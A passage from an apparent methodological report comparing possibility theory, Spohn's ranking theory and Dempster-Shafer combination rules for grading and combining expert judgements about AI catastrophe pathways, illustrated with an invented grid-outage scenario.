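An analyst should allow incomparable events when ranking them would require a judgement that her evidence doesn't support. Informed experts may rank two events in opposite orders, or the evidence about them may be of different kinds. In the outage table, for example, A and B both have a surprise of 1, but A's grade comes from tests of a model and B's comes largely from records of break-ins. To check whether this is a tie, she can imagine that A became slightly more plausible, say because testers got past the model's safeguards a little more often. If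 A and B were equally plausible before, A should now rank higher, so if she still can't choose between them, they were incomparable.

Gaps in the ranking make it harder to use. Two incomparable values have no maximum, so the third axiom no longer applies, and the analyst may have no rule for working out the plausibility of "A or B" from the plausibilities of A and B. She may also be unable to say which of several pathways ranks first. A company that can afford only one new defence would still have to choose between them, but it would know that it was doing so on other grounds.

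### Spohn's objections

Spohn has two objections to possibility theory. One is that Dubois and Prade never settled what a degree of possibility measures. They apply the word to anything with the right formal structure, so nobody can say how to find out whether a person's degree is 0.75 or 0.6. The other is that the theory's axioms have a less clear justification than those of his own ranking theory, which follow from requirements on consistent belief.

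Dubois, Prade and Smets largely concede the point about measurement. They write that numerical possibility lacked the "wealth of operational definitions" that other theories had, and they offer one based on bets. Somebody might bet on the three outcomes of the break-in at rates of 7/12 for no outage, 4/12 for a short one and 1/12 for a long one. Many belief functions would lead to these rates. Dubois, Prade and Smets choose the one that assumes least about what the person believes, and prove that its sets are always nested, so it yields a possibility measure.

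A state's possibility is a sum with one term for each state on the list, including itself. Each term is the smaller of the two states' rates. For a long outage the sum is 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12, or 0.25. For a short outage it is 4/12 + 4/12 + 1/12, or 0.75, and for no outage it is 1. These are the degrees in the table. If the person bet on all three outcomes at equal rates, each would have a possibility of 1, which represents full ignorance.

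The definition is exact but not much help with AI risk, because it starts from one person's bets and so has the same weakness as Savage's theorem. The paper also mentions a simpler way to avoid the measurement problem, which is to rank events without assigning them numbers. The analyst then only has to say which of two events would surprise her more, and she can do that for steps A, T and C.

Spohn's other objection is that there are several definitions of conditional possibility, the possibility of one event given another, and little guidance on which to use. One definition takes minimums and needs only an ordering of degrees of possibility. Another divides one degree by another, as with conditional probabilities. Spohn argues in *A Survey of Ranking Theory* (2009) that the first has unacceptable results. Under that definition, the possibility of B given A is always either 1 or the same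 as the possibility of "A and B". He finds the second much better, but points out that it makes possibility theory formally equivalent to ranking theory.

Dubois and Prade answer that the choice depends on the scale. The analyst should use the minimum if only the order of the degrees matters, and divide if the numbers themselves are meaningful. This is a good answer for the qualitative case, where division would make no sense. But they admit that the minimum has "limited expressiveness", because new evidence can't raise an event's possibility gradually. They also mention another numerical definition, so the scale doesn't settle the choice completely. They consider ranking theory a special case of numerical possibility theory and deny that it is really qualitative, since it involves adding and subtracting grades. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the distances between her grades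 mean anything before she can revise them to reflect new evidence.

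## Grading events by ranks of disbelief

Ranking theory assumes that the distances between grades are meaningful. Spohn designed it as a theory of belief in the everyday sense of taking something to be true. Most people believe that their train will run tomorrow without being certain of it. Spohn complains that economists tend to equate belief with certainty, as if anyone less than certain had only degrees of belief and no beliefs. A ranking function records both what a person believes and how firmly they believe it.

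### The axioms

A ranking function gives every event A a rank, written κ(A), which is either infinity or a whole number from 0 up. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, state its axioms as follows:

1. The set of all the states has rank 0.
2. The empty set has an infinite rank.
3. The rank of "A or B" is the smaller of the two ranks: κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B)).

The third axiom takes a minimum where possibility theory takes a maximum, because a high rank means firm disbelief. *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (2013) first assigns each state a whole number, with at least one state at 0, and then gives each event the lowest number among its states.

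A person disbelieves A if κ(A) is above 0, and believes A if she disbelieves its negation. If A and its negation both have rank 0, she suspends judgement. The two-sided rank, κ(not A) − κ(A), is positive if she believes A, negative if she disbelieves it, and zero if she suspends judgement.

Suppose the analyst uses her grades of surprise as ranks for the three outcomes of a break-in at the grid operator:

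| Event | Rank | Rank of its negation | Two-sided rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short outage | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Long outage | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Short or long outage | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| No outage or a short one | 0 | 3 | 3 |

She believes that there will be no outage, and believes more firmly that there won't be a long one.

*A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (Giang and Shenoy, 2013) describes how to convert between ranks and possibilities. A rank of κ becomes a possibility of c^(−κ), where c is any constant above 1. If c is 2, the ranks 0, 1 and 3 become possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.125. To convert a possibility to a rank, the analyst takes its negative logarithm to base c and drops any fraction. Her earlier possibilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.25 would then become ranks of 0, 0 and 2, and she would no longer disbelieve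 in a short outage. This happens because the conversion depends on the spacing of the possibilities, which she had set evenly when only their order mattered.

### Belief above a threshold

Someone who says she believes something may hesitate when asked whether she really believes it. Ranking theory allows for this with a threshold, z. A person believes A if the rank of its negation is above z, and she suspends judgement if A's two-sided rank lies between −z and z. With a threshold of 0, the analyst believes there will be no outage. With a threshold of 1, she no longer believes this, but she still believes there won't be a long outage. With a threshold of 3, she believes neither claim.

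At every threshold z, her beliefs are closed under "and", meaning that if she believes A and believes B, she also believes "A and B". As with necessity, the rank of "not (A and B)" is the smaller of the ranks of "not A" and "not B", so if both of those are above z, it is too. The same argument extends to any number of beliefs.

Her beliefs are also consistent, because A and its negation can't both have ranks above 0, just as they can't both have possibilities below 1. Kern-Isberner and colleagues point out that the axioms are equivalent to requiring beliefs to be consistent and closed at every threshold. Spohn finds this justification missing from possibility theory.

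A common objection is that nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Spohn replies that the idealization comes earlier, when a theory treats beliefs as attitudes to sets of states. Two sentences that are true in the same states then express the same belief, even if their equivalence is hard to see. Probability theory involves the same idealization because it gives both sentences the same probability.

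### Conditional ranks

The conditional rank of B given A is the rank of both together minus the rank of A:

κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

Moving κ(A) to the other side gives the law of conjunction:

κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A)

In the outage example, let A be the event that the group gets help from the model and B be a break-in. A has a rank of 1, and B has a rank of 1 given A, so the two together have a rank of 2. Kern-Isberner and colleagues explain the sum by considering how "A and B" could be false. A may be false, which contributes the first 1, or A may be true and B false, which contributes the second.

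Shackle never settled on a rule for the potential surprise of "A and B". According to Spohn, he first used the larger of the two surprises, then tried other versions, and eventually considered their sum but rejected it without a convincing reason. Under his first rule, getting help and then breaking in would be no more surprising than getting help alone.

Conditional ranks also separate two meanings of "if". Kern-Isberner and colleagues use the example of Tweetie, about whom somebody knows nothing but whom she doesn't take for a penguin. Her ranks might be:

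| | Bird, not a penguin | Penguin and bird | Neither | Penguin, not a bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can fly | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Cannot fly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The lowest rank in the penguin columns is 1, so she believes that Tweetie isn't a penguin. By closure, she also believes that Tweetie either isn't a penguin or can fly, which is what "if Tweetie is a penguin, it can fly" means in elementary logic. But given that Tweetie is a penguin, flying has a conditional rank of 4 − 1 = 3, so if she supposes that Tweetie is a penguin, she believes that it can't fly.

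An AI company could make the same kind of mistake. If it believes that nobody will steal its model, it must also believe that either nobody will steal the model or the grid operator will contain the resulting attack. The second belief follows from the first whether or not the operator could contain an attack. To assess the pathway, the company has to ask what it would expect if the theft had happened, so the later grades in the outage table are conditional. It should also give theft a finite rank, because an infinite rank would leave the ranks conditional on theft undefined.

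One event can support another without making it believable. Spohn calls A a reason for B if the two-sided rank of B is higher given A than given its negation. Suppose a break-in has a rank of 5 for a group with neither the model's help nor a stolen copy. The least surprising way in for a group without the model's help is then to steal a copy first, which has a rank of 2 + 1 = 3. The two-sided rank of a break-in is therefore −1 with the model's help and −3 without it. Spohn would call the help an insufficient reason to expect a break-in, because the analyst still disbelieves that one will happen.

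Spohn prefers to derive the third axiom from conditional ranks. He requires a person's beliefs to remain consistent under any supposition she considers possible. If she supposes "A or B", she can't disbelieve both A and B, so at least one of them must have a conditional rank of 0. By the definition of conditional rank, that one has the same rank as "A or B". The other can't have a lower rank, because its conditional rank would then be negative. The rank of "A or B" is therefore the smaller of the ranks of A and B.

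### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that under a simpler theory, on which people believe whatever they consider probable enough, their beliefs can contradict each other. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Somebody who believes everything with a probability of at least 99% believes of each ticket that it will lose. She believes that the first ten will all lose, which has a probability of exactly 99%, but not that the first eleven will. She also believes that one ticket will win, so her beliefs can't all be true.

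Raising the threshold above 99.9% solves the problem for this lottery, but a larger lottery brings it back. Some philosophers conclude that someone who believes A and believes B needn't believe "A and B". Spohn objects that anybody who holds the first two beliefs without the third has "not grasped conjunction at all".

Ranks prevent the paradox. One of the 1,000 tickets must win, so the claim that ticket 1 wins, or ticket 2 wins, or any other ticket wins has a rank of 0. By the third axiom, the claim that a particular ticket wins must then have a rank of 0 for at least one ticket. If the person has no reason to treat the tickets differently, that claim must have a rank of 0 for every ticket, and she suspends judgement about each of them.

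The drawback of this consistency is that events with very different probabilities can have the same rank. Suppose the criminal group will attack exactly one of 1,000 equally exposed grid operators. An attack on any given operator has rank 0, so no operator may believe that it will be spared. That caution is sensible, but the rank would also be 0 if there were only two possible targets, even though each operator's chance of being attacked would be 50% instead of 0.1%.

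Closure also doesn't account for the way small doubts add up. An inspector who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent safety claims should give only about a 37% probability to their all being true. If she instead believes each claim with a two-sided rank of 3, she must believe just as firmly that they are all true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. Under ranking theory she can't rationally believe both, though many people find her position more reasonable than the theory's.

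### Tying belief to probability

If a person believes every claim whose probability is above a threshold, her beliefs are sometimes closed under "and", meaning that whenever she believes two claims, she also believes their conjunction. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove exactly when this happens, assuming that every state has a probability above zero. The person must have a strongest belief, one that implies all her others, and each state in it must be more probable than all the states outside it put together. If the strongest belief contains n states, its probability must therefore be above n/(n + 1).

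Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 50% to no outage, 40% to a short one and 10% to a long one. With a threshold of 75% for belief, her strongest belief is that there won't be a long outage. No outage and a short outage are each more probable than a long one, so her beliefs are closed, meaning that she believes everything that follows from them. With a threshold of 55%, she would believe that there won't be a long outage (90%) and that there won't be a short one (60%), but not that there will be no outage (50%), even though this follows from the other two beliefs. For a lottery with 1,000 equally probable tickets, only a threshold above 99.9% gives closure, and then she believes only what is certain.

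The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has built a theory of belief on a similar condition. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains his main idea that a person's strongest belief should be resilient to new information. With a threshold of one half, the belief must remain more probable than not after she learns anything compatible with it. In the example, "no long outage" is stable. If the analyst learned that there would be some outage, its probability would fall only from 90% to 80%. With a finite number of states, the stable events are always nested, much like the sets of states below successive ranks.

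Leitgeb's condition keeps a person's beliefs stable as a whole, which *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes from the stability of each single belief. New information that contradicts her strongest belief can make another of her beliefs improbable, even if it is compatible with that other belief.

Stability also depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. Suppose she splits the short outage into ten lengths, each with a probability of 4%. None of these is more probable than a long outage, at 10%, so "no long outage" is no longer stable. The only stable event left is the set of all states. She would have to give up her belief merely because she had distinguished lengths of short outage, without learning anything about long ones. Spohn finds this dependence intolerable, and under ranking theory her belief would survive the split.

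Others find Leitgeb's theory too sceptical. Douven and Rott describe an earlier paper in which Rott calculated how often a randomly chosen set of probabilities would leave a person with any informative beliefs. This happened much more often under a similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly than under Leitgeb's. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) also derives beliefs from probabilities but rejects the stability requirement, partly because stability puts implausible limits on what people can believe at any one time.

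### Ranks as orders of magnitude

Despite the lottery paradox, the rules for ranks closely resemble the rules for probabilities:

| Probability | Ranks |
|---|---|
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B can't both happen | κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B)) |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A) |
| P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A) | κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A) |

Spohn reports that replacing sums with minimums, products with sums, and quotients with differences turns almost any theorem about probability into a theorem about ranks.

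Ranks of disbelief behave like exponents. Let a rank of k stand for a probability of ε^k, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Ranks of 1 and 3 then stand for probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001. Multiplying these probabilities gives ε^4, so the ranks are added. Adding the probabilities gives 0.010001, which is almost the same as the larger probability alone, so the sum has a rank of about 1, the smaller of the two. The match is exact only if ε is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

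*An Order of Magnitude Calculus* (2013) shows that probabilities known only by their order of magnitude differ from ranking functions only in their labels, and concludes that a justification of one also justifies the other. This reading is attractive for risk analysis because a rank would then have a familiar meaning, the order of magnitude of a probability. An expert who couldn't choose between 1% and 2% might still be able to say that one event is far less likely than another.

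Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, convert probabilities to ranks by giving a probability p rank k if it is at most ε^k but above ε^(k+1). They point out that an infinitesimal ε is useless in practice, because every probability between 0.05 and 0.95 would get rank 0. The analyst has to choose an ordinary number for ε instead, and then the rules for ranks no longer exactly match those for probabilities.

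In the outage example, the analyst gave step B a rank of 1 and a probability of 20%. She gave C, the operator's failure to contain the attack, a rank of 3. B's rank and probability agree if ε is 0.2, which would give C a probability between 0.16% and 0.8%. They also agree if ε is 0.4, which would give C a probability between about 2.6% and 6.4%. The analyst had already decided that she had no basis for a probability of C. The order-of-magnitude reading would give her one anyway, and it would depend on a value of ε she had no reason to choose.

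Converting probabilities into ranks can even reverse their ordering, as *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (2013) warns. Suppose ε is 0.2 and ten mutually exclusive events each have a probability of 0.4%. Each has a rank of 3, so by the third axiom "one of the ten happens" also has a rank of 3, even though its probability is 4%. A single event with a probability of 3% has a rank of 2, so the analyst would disbelieve the more probable event more firmly.

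### Why Spohn keeps the two theories apart

Spohn accepts the formal resemblance but rejects the order-of-magnitude reading. If ε is infinitesimal, a person's beliefs are all but certain. Spohn would bet his life on an event whose probability was only infinitesimally below 1, but not on most of what he believes. If ε is an ordinary number, belief becomes high probability again and the lottery paradox returns. Equating belief with a probability of exactly 1 doesn't help either, because the usual rules never let a person lower a probability of 1, and people often give up beliefs.

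He also thinks the two theories have different purposes. A 20% probability of a break-in can be well or badly informed, but unlike a belief, it is neither true nor false, whether or not the break-in happens. Philosophers who study knowledge ask about true beliefs, and he argues that ranks help them in a way that probabilities don't.

Spohn admits that he doesn't know how ranks and probabilities are related. Until someone has a convincing account, he recommends developing the two theories independently, a policy he calls "methodological separatism". In his 2009 survey, he concedes that this position is harsh and adopts it only as a method.

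The analyst followed this policy when she recorded B's rank and probability side by side. But if next year's records showed that 60% of such break-ins succeeded, she couldn't use the policy to judge whether a rank of 1 had been wrong. Spohn's objections to the order-of-magnitude reading are good, but without that reading ranks lose their most obvious link to evidence.

### Justifying the distances

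The analyst can't replace ranks 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 5 and 20, as she could with grades on a purely ordinal scale. With the original ranks, getting the model's help and then breaking into the network has a rank of 1 + 1 = 2, the same as stealing the model. With the new ranks, it would still have a rank of 2, but stealing the model would have a rank of 5. The spacing between the ranks of single steps therefore affects the order of their combinations. The only change that makes no difference is multiplying all the ranks and the belief threshold by the same number.

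If an analyst fixes the distances between ranks, she can use a rule for conjunctions in which each additional obstacle raises a pathway's rank of disbelief. She can also revise conditional ranks gradually as evidence arrives. Under the minimum-based rule of possibility theory, by contrast, a pathway with five mildly surprising steps is no more surprising than a pathway with one such step.

She then has to defend the distances. Spohn and Matthias Hild showed how to measure a person's ranks from the way she gives up beliefs, but their method doesn't test whether the evidence supports those ranks. She can roughly check the distances herself with the law of conjunction. A rank of 3 for C means that the operator's failure to contain the attack would surprise her as much as three independent events of rank 1 happening together.

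Spohn suggests a way to tie ranks to facts without using probability. When a ranking function expresses a law, the rank of a possible course of events can be the number of exceptions to the law it contains. The analyst might justify C's rank in a similar way if a long outage required three separate protections to fail, each of which normally works. She would still have to argue that the three failures are equally surprising and that an attacker couldn't cause them all with one action. If she can't, she should treat her grades only as an ordering and not add them.

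## Obtaining the grades and combining experts

The outage example uses invented grades. In a real assessment, the analyst would have to get them from experts on AI models, criminal groups and power grids, and how she asks can change their answers. If the experts disagree, she also has to combine their grades, and two experts may mean different things by the same word or number.

### Asking for grades

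The simplest method is to ask the expert which of two events would be more surprising, and to repeat this for every pair. The outage has four steps and so six pairs, while an assessment with twenty steps would have 190. Sometimes the answers are circular, for instance if an expert finds T more surprising than A, C more surprising than T, and A more surprising than C. No ranking fits all three answers, so the analyst has to ask again. Because the grades are conditional, each question must also state which steps have already happened.

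Comparisons put the steps in order but don't assign them levels of surprise. The analyst can define each level with a reference event. A surprise of 1 might correspond to ransomware shutting down a local hospital's computers this year, a 2 to the theft of a big software company's secret source code, and a 3 to a storm that cuts off the region's power for more than a week. The expert looks for the reference event that would surprise her about as much as the step. Dice rolls make poor reference events because an expert who says that a step would surprise her as much as three sixes in a row has in effect given it a probability of 1 in 216, which she can't justify.

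Events without precedent need extra care. In *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, Goulding and Friedman asked people about 80 events that ranged from ordinary to impossible. Participants rated either whether an event was possible or whether it was similar to events they knew had happened, and the average ratings were strongly correlated. An expert might therefore give a new kind of attack a high grade of surprise only because it is unlike anything she knows. The analyst can guard against this by asking Shackle's question: what stands in the way of the attack?

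In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon found that people tend to use "possible" for the largest outcomes in a range and "certain" for the smallest, although both extremes are unlikely. If the analyst asks what length of outage is possible, the expert may give the longest one they can imagine. It is safer to specify a length and ask how surprising an outage of that length would be.

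### Building grades from statements

Experts often find it easier to say what they are fairly sure of than to grade every outcome. Dubois and Prade show how to turn such statements into degrees of possibility. If an expert is certain of a claim to degree α, every outcome in which the claim is true keeps a possibility of 1, and every other outcome gets 1 − α. If she makes several claims, each outcome gets the lowest value that any of them gives it.

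Suppose that a grid expert is certain to degree 0.25 that a break-in won't cause any outage, and certain to degree 0.75 that it won't cause a long one. A short outage would contradict only the first claim, so its possibility is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A long outage would contradict both claims, so its possibility is the lower of 0.75 and 1 − 0.75, which is 0.25. The expert's two statements therefore give the same degrees that the analyst chose earlier.

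Dubois and Prade also describe a version that produces ranks. Each claim has a penalty, and the rank of a state is the sum of the penalties for the claims it contradicts. If "no outage" has a penalty of 1 and "no long outage" has a penalty of 2, a short outage has a rank of 1 and a long one has a rank of 3, as in the earlier table. The analyst can ask about each penalty separately, but she still has to justify adding them.

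To produce a pure ordering, an expert only needs to state general rules that allow exceptions. She might say that break-ins generally cause no outage, and that if there is an outage, it is generally short. A rule "if A, then generally B" means that "A and B" is more possible than "A and not B". The analyst ranks each state as high as the rules allow. No outage comes first, a short outage second because of the first rule, and a long outage third because of the second. Experts would be used to talking this way, and nobody has to invent a number.

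For quantities such as repair times, experts should give intervals. An engineer might be 80% confident that repairs would take between two and ten days, and 95% confident of between one and thirty. Times in the narrower interval get a possibility of 1, times only in the wider one get 0.2, and all others get 0.05. On the quantitative reading, these possibilities are upper limits on probability, so the method suits an engineer with experience of repairs better than someone guessing about criminals.

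### Measuring ranks from changes of belief

The distances between ranks must be meaningful, and none of these questions guarantees that they are. Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, solved this problem in theory by proving that an observer can recover a person's ranks, up to a choice of unit, from which beliefs she keeps when she gives others up. Giving up a belief without adopting its opposite is called contraction.

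Suppose an expert believes that a break-in will cause no outage. Her ranks, which the analyst doesn't know, are 1 for an outage of an hour, 2 for a day, 3 for a week and 5 for a month. The analyst can compare the distances between these ranks in three steps.

1. She asks the expert to give up the belief that the outage will last neither an hour nor a day. The expert stops ruling out the hour but still rules out the day, so the day has the higher rank. What remains of her disbelief in the day is the difference, 2 − 1 = 1.
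2. She asks her to give up the belief that it will last neither a week nor a month. The expert stops ruling out the week, and her remaining disbelief in the month is 5 − 3 = 2.
3. She asks her to give up the belief that it will last neither a day nor a month. The expert stops ruling out the day but still rules out the month. The distance from a week to a month is therefore greater than the distance from an hour to a day.

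With enough comparisons of this kind, the analyst can work out all the ranks except for their unit. Ranks of 2, 4, 6 and 10 would lead to the same answers as 1, 2, 3 and 5. The proof requires many propositions, including at least six mutually exclusive ones at every finite rank. *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Spohn, 2007) lists the laws that the answers must also obey. For example, if two events can't both happen, it mustn't matter which of them the expert stops ruling out first. If her answers break these laws, no set of ranks fits them.

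The result rebuts the objection that ranks are arbitrary numbers, but it would be a very poor basis for a questionnaire. The expert would have to remember which beliefs she had pretended to give up, and answer many more questions about outages than she has opinions on the subject.

It also doesn't solve the problem of comparing ranks between people. If one expert gives T and C ranks of 2 and 3, and another gives them 4 and 6, the second may disbelieve both events twice as firmly or may use a unit half the size. The analyst can see that both put C at one and a half times the rank of T, because that ratio doesn't depend on the unit. Spohn likens this to the old problem in economics of comparing how much two people value something, and suspects it is just as important.

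### Experiments on possibility and ranks

Grades of possibility would be easier to elicit if people already judged uncertainty in a similar way. Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné (2003) ran four experiments on this in *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty*. The first two tested the basic measures of possibility theory. They then used a new response scale, the Ψ-scale, to compare people's judgements of "A and B" and "A or B" with the rules of possibility theory and probability theory. They concluded that human judgement is essentially qualitative and closer to possibility than to probability. Expert radiologists also used a qualitative rule of thumb for "and".

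In a related experiment, four experienced radiologists looked at 24 films and rated their confidence in their diagnoses. Their confidence that two diagnoses were both correct was consistent with the lower of their confidences in each. Four people are a small sample, and the result supports only part of the theory. The minimum rule for "and" holds for necessity but not always for possibility, since two diagnoses can each be fully possible yet exclude each other. The radiologists also gave the same ratings whether the researchers asked for probabilities or degrees of possibility, which suggests that an analyst can't get a different kind of judgement just by renaming the scale.

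In *Behavioural And Theoretical Support for Ranking Theory as an Alternative Model*, Go and Anderson tested ranking theory on students in five experiments. In the first three, with 168, 63 and 200 participants, students graded their surprise at things like September temperatures in Boston, from 0 for no surprise to infinity for the impossible. Most obeyed the rule that an event and its negation can't both be surprising. The experiments didn't directly test the minimum rule for "or", which is much more distinctive of ranking theory.

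In these experiments, a logarithmic formula based on the students' stated probabilities explained only 3.9% of the variance in their ranks. Go and Anderson take this as a sign that ranks measure something other than probability. It could also mean that the students used an unfamiliar, unlimited scale in different ways.

In the fourth experiment, 201 students played hide-and-seek against a computer that chose rooms with fixed probabilities. When it chose three rooms equally often, 115 students gave matching ranks and 66 gave matching probabilities. But a student who had noticed nothing could also give all three rooms a rank of 0, so the comparison is biased towards ranks.

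The last experiment used Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities is consistent with both preferences. About 31% of the students bet this way in at least three of four rounds, but only 8.6% gave ranks with the same pattern. The lower figure is weaker evidence for ranks than it seems, because someone who wouldn't be surprised by any colour ranks everything 0 and can't show the pattern.

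Go and Anderson also tried an urn of 1,000 balls, of which 997 were green and three were red, black or yellow. The median rank rose from 4 to 97.5, which is so close to 100 that some students may have been answering in percentages. An analyst who asks experts for ranks without reference events could easily get the same mixture of ranks and percentages.

### Lohn's two extra questions

Lohn asks the usual question of how probable an AI catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. His example is a six-sided die of which somebody has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

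She knows of one star among six sides, so her Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides can't show a star, which leaves a Plausibility of 4/6. If she assumes that the unseen sides resemble the ones she has seen, the probability is 1/3. Lohn writes her uncertainty as a triplet of her certainty that the event will happen, her certainty that it won't, and her ignorance, which add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). In Dempster-Shafer theory, these are the weights on "star", "no star" and the set containing both.

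Triplets let an analyst distinguish experts who give the same probability. Lohn shows that a probability of 25% could come from (0.25, 0.75, 0) or from (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). The first expert thinks she has all the relevant evidence and that most of it counts against catastrophe. The second knows almost nothing and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.997.

An analyst can also use the third number to discount an unreliable expert. If she considers the expert only 30% reliable, she multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, so (0.2, 0.8, 0) becomes (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). Lohn would treat a witness in court the same way. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man, the jury has a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but the remaining 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence.

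To convert a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides the certainty of catastrophe, C, by the sum of C and N, the certainty of no catastrophe. This is only one choice among several. Dubois and Prade describe another, which splits ignorance equally between the outcomes and gives C + I/2, where I is ignorance. The choice matters a great deal:

| Triplet | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| The die: (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) | 33% | 42% |
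| Sceptic: (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned: (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) | 25% | 50% |
| Slight evidence, all of it for: (0.001, 0, 0.999) | 100% | 50% |

Lohn uses the second and third triplets to show how the sceptical and concerned groups, whose probabilities differed 250-fold, might have the same Belief. If ignorance is split equally, their probabilities differ only by a factor of two. The last row shows a serious fault in Lohn's formula, which turns a little evidence into certainty when there is no opposing evidence. Equal splitting avoids this, but its result depends on how many outcomes the analyst lists, as with any probability based on symmetry. The analyst would do better to report Belief and Plausibility as they are.

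### Combining two triplets

Lohn then considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each is certain to the remaining degree that there will be no catastrophe, their triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0). Dempster's rule treats them as independent sources and multiplies every weight from one by every weight from the other:

| First expert | Second expert | Product | Result |
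|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.03 | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | No catastrophe, 0.80 | 0.12 | Conflict |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.17 | Conflict |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | No catastrophe, 0.80 | 0.68 | No catastrophe |

The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.71, so that they add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and the triplet is (0.042, 0.958, 0). Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives (0.03, 0.68, 0.29). The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.32 under Yager's rule, compared with 0.042 under Dempster's.

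The combined figure of 4% is lower than either expert's 15% or 20% because the rule treats each expert as bringing new evidence, most of it against catastrophe. Together they therefore make a stronger case against it than either does alone. If their remaining 85% and 80% stood for ignorance, the triplets would be (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.20, 0, 0.80), and the combined Belief in catastrophe would be 0.32. The same two percentages can thus give 4% or 32%, which is reason enough to ask Lohn's second extra question.

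Lohn mentions that combination rules can produce paradoxical results and cites Zadeh, whose best-known counterexample involves two doctors diagnosing a patient. One assigns a weight of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of their weights for it is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict and divides 0.0001 by itself, which gives the tumour a Belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves the tumour at 0.0001 and assigns the other 0.9999 to ignorance.

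A defender of Dempster's rule can blame the inputs, because each doctor completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis and at least one of them must have been wrong to do so. If the analyst considers each doctor 90% reliable and assigns the remaining 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 0.47 each and the tumour about 0.01. This answer is sensible, but the analyst has to remember to discount the doctors' opinions before combining them.

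### Experts who share evidence

Both rules assume that the experts are independent, meaning that one expert's being wrong gives no information about whether the other is wrong. But AI experts usually read the same papers and rely on the same tests. If a company's test misses a dangerous ability, everyone who trusted it makes the same mistake, and multiplying their weights counts one piece of evidence several times.

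The error grows quickly with the number of experts. Suppose ten experts have read the same report and all say 20%, so their combined evidence is still only that report. If each expert assigns the remaining 80% to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a Belief in catastrophe of about one in a million. If each leaves the 80% unassigned to represent ignorance, the rule gives 0.89.

For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. With two experts, the analyst multiplies their weights for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The triplets (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0) then give a Belief of 0.17, between the experts' figures. Zeros are dangerous here too. If one expert gives (0.2, 0, 0.8) and another gives (0.2, 0.8, 0), each has a zero where the other has 0.8, so only catastrophe keeps a nonzero weight and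 its Belief becomes 1.

Possibility theory has a simpler remedy. Dubois and Prade combine possibilities by taking the minimum when sources depend on each other and the product when they are independent. If ten experts who read the same report all give C a possibility of 0.25, the combined possibility is still 0.25.

Lohn acknowledges many of these difficulties. He says that different rules can lead to strange and varied results, which he calls "an important shortcoming", and that no technique is always best. People may also be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability because they have had less practice. However, it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether she is right. There are too few catastrophes to test this. He defends the method mainly as a clearer way to think and talk about risk.

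It is clearer but does little to rank pathways. Lohn expects high ignorance to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that might lead governments to act. But pathways that nobody has studied would then tie near the top, as they do in possibility theory.

Probabilistic and possibilistic methods of combining experts can also differ in how much weight they give to confident experts. *Probabilistic or possibilistic expert knowledge modeling?* (Kenyeres, Abonyi and Kummer, 2025) compares the two using ten experts' interval estimates of nine properties of a waste-sorting system. The usual probabilistic method favours experts who give narrow intervals. It did better than the possibilistic method when those experts were more accurate, and worse when they were less accurate. Earlier research on many datasets had found no significant difference between the methods on average. The waste-sorting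 estimates could be checked against measurements, but an analyst of AI catastrophes usually can't find out whether her most confident experts are her most accurate.

### Combining orderings and checking words

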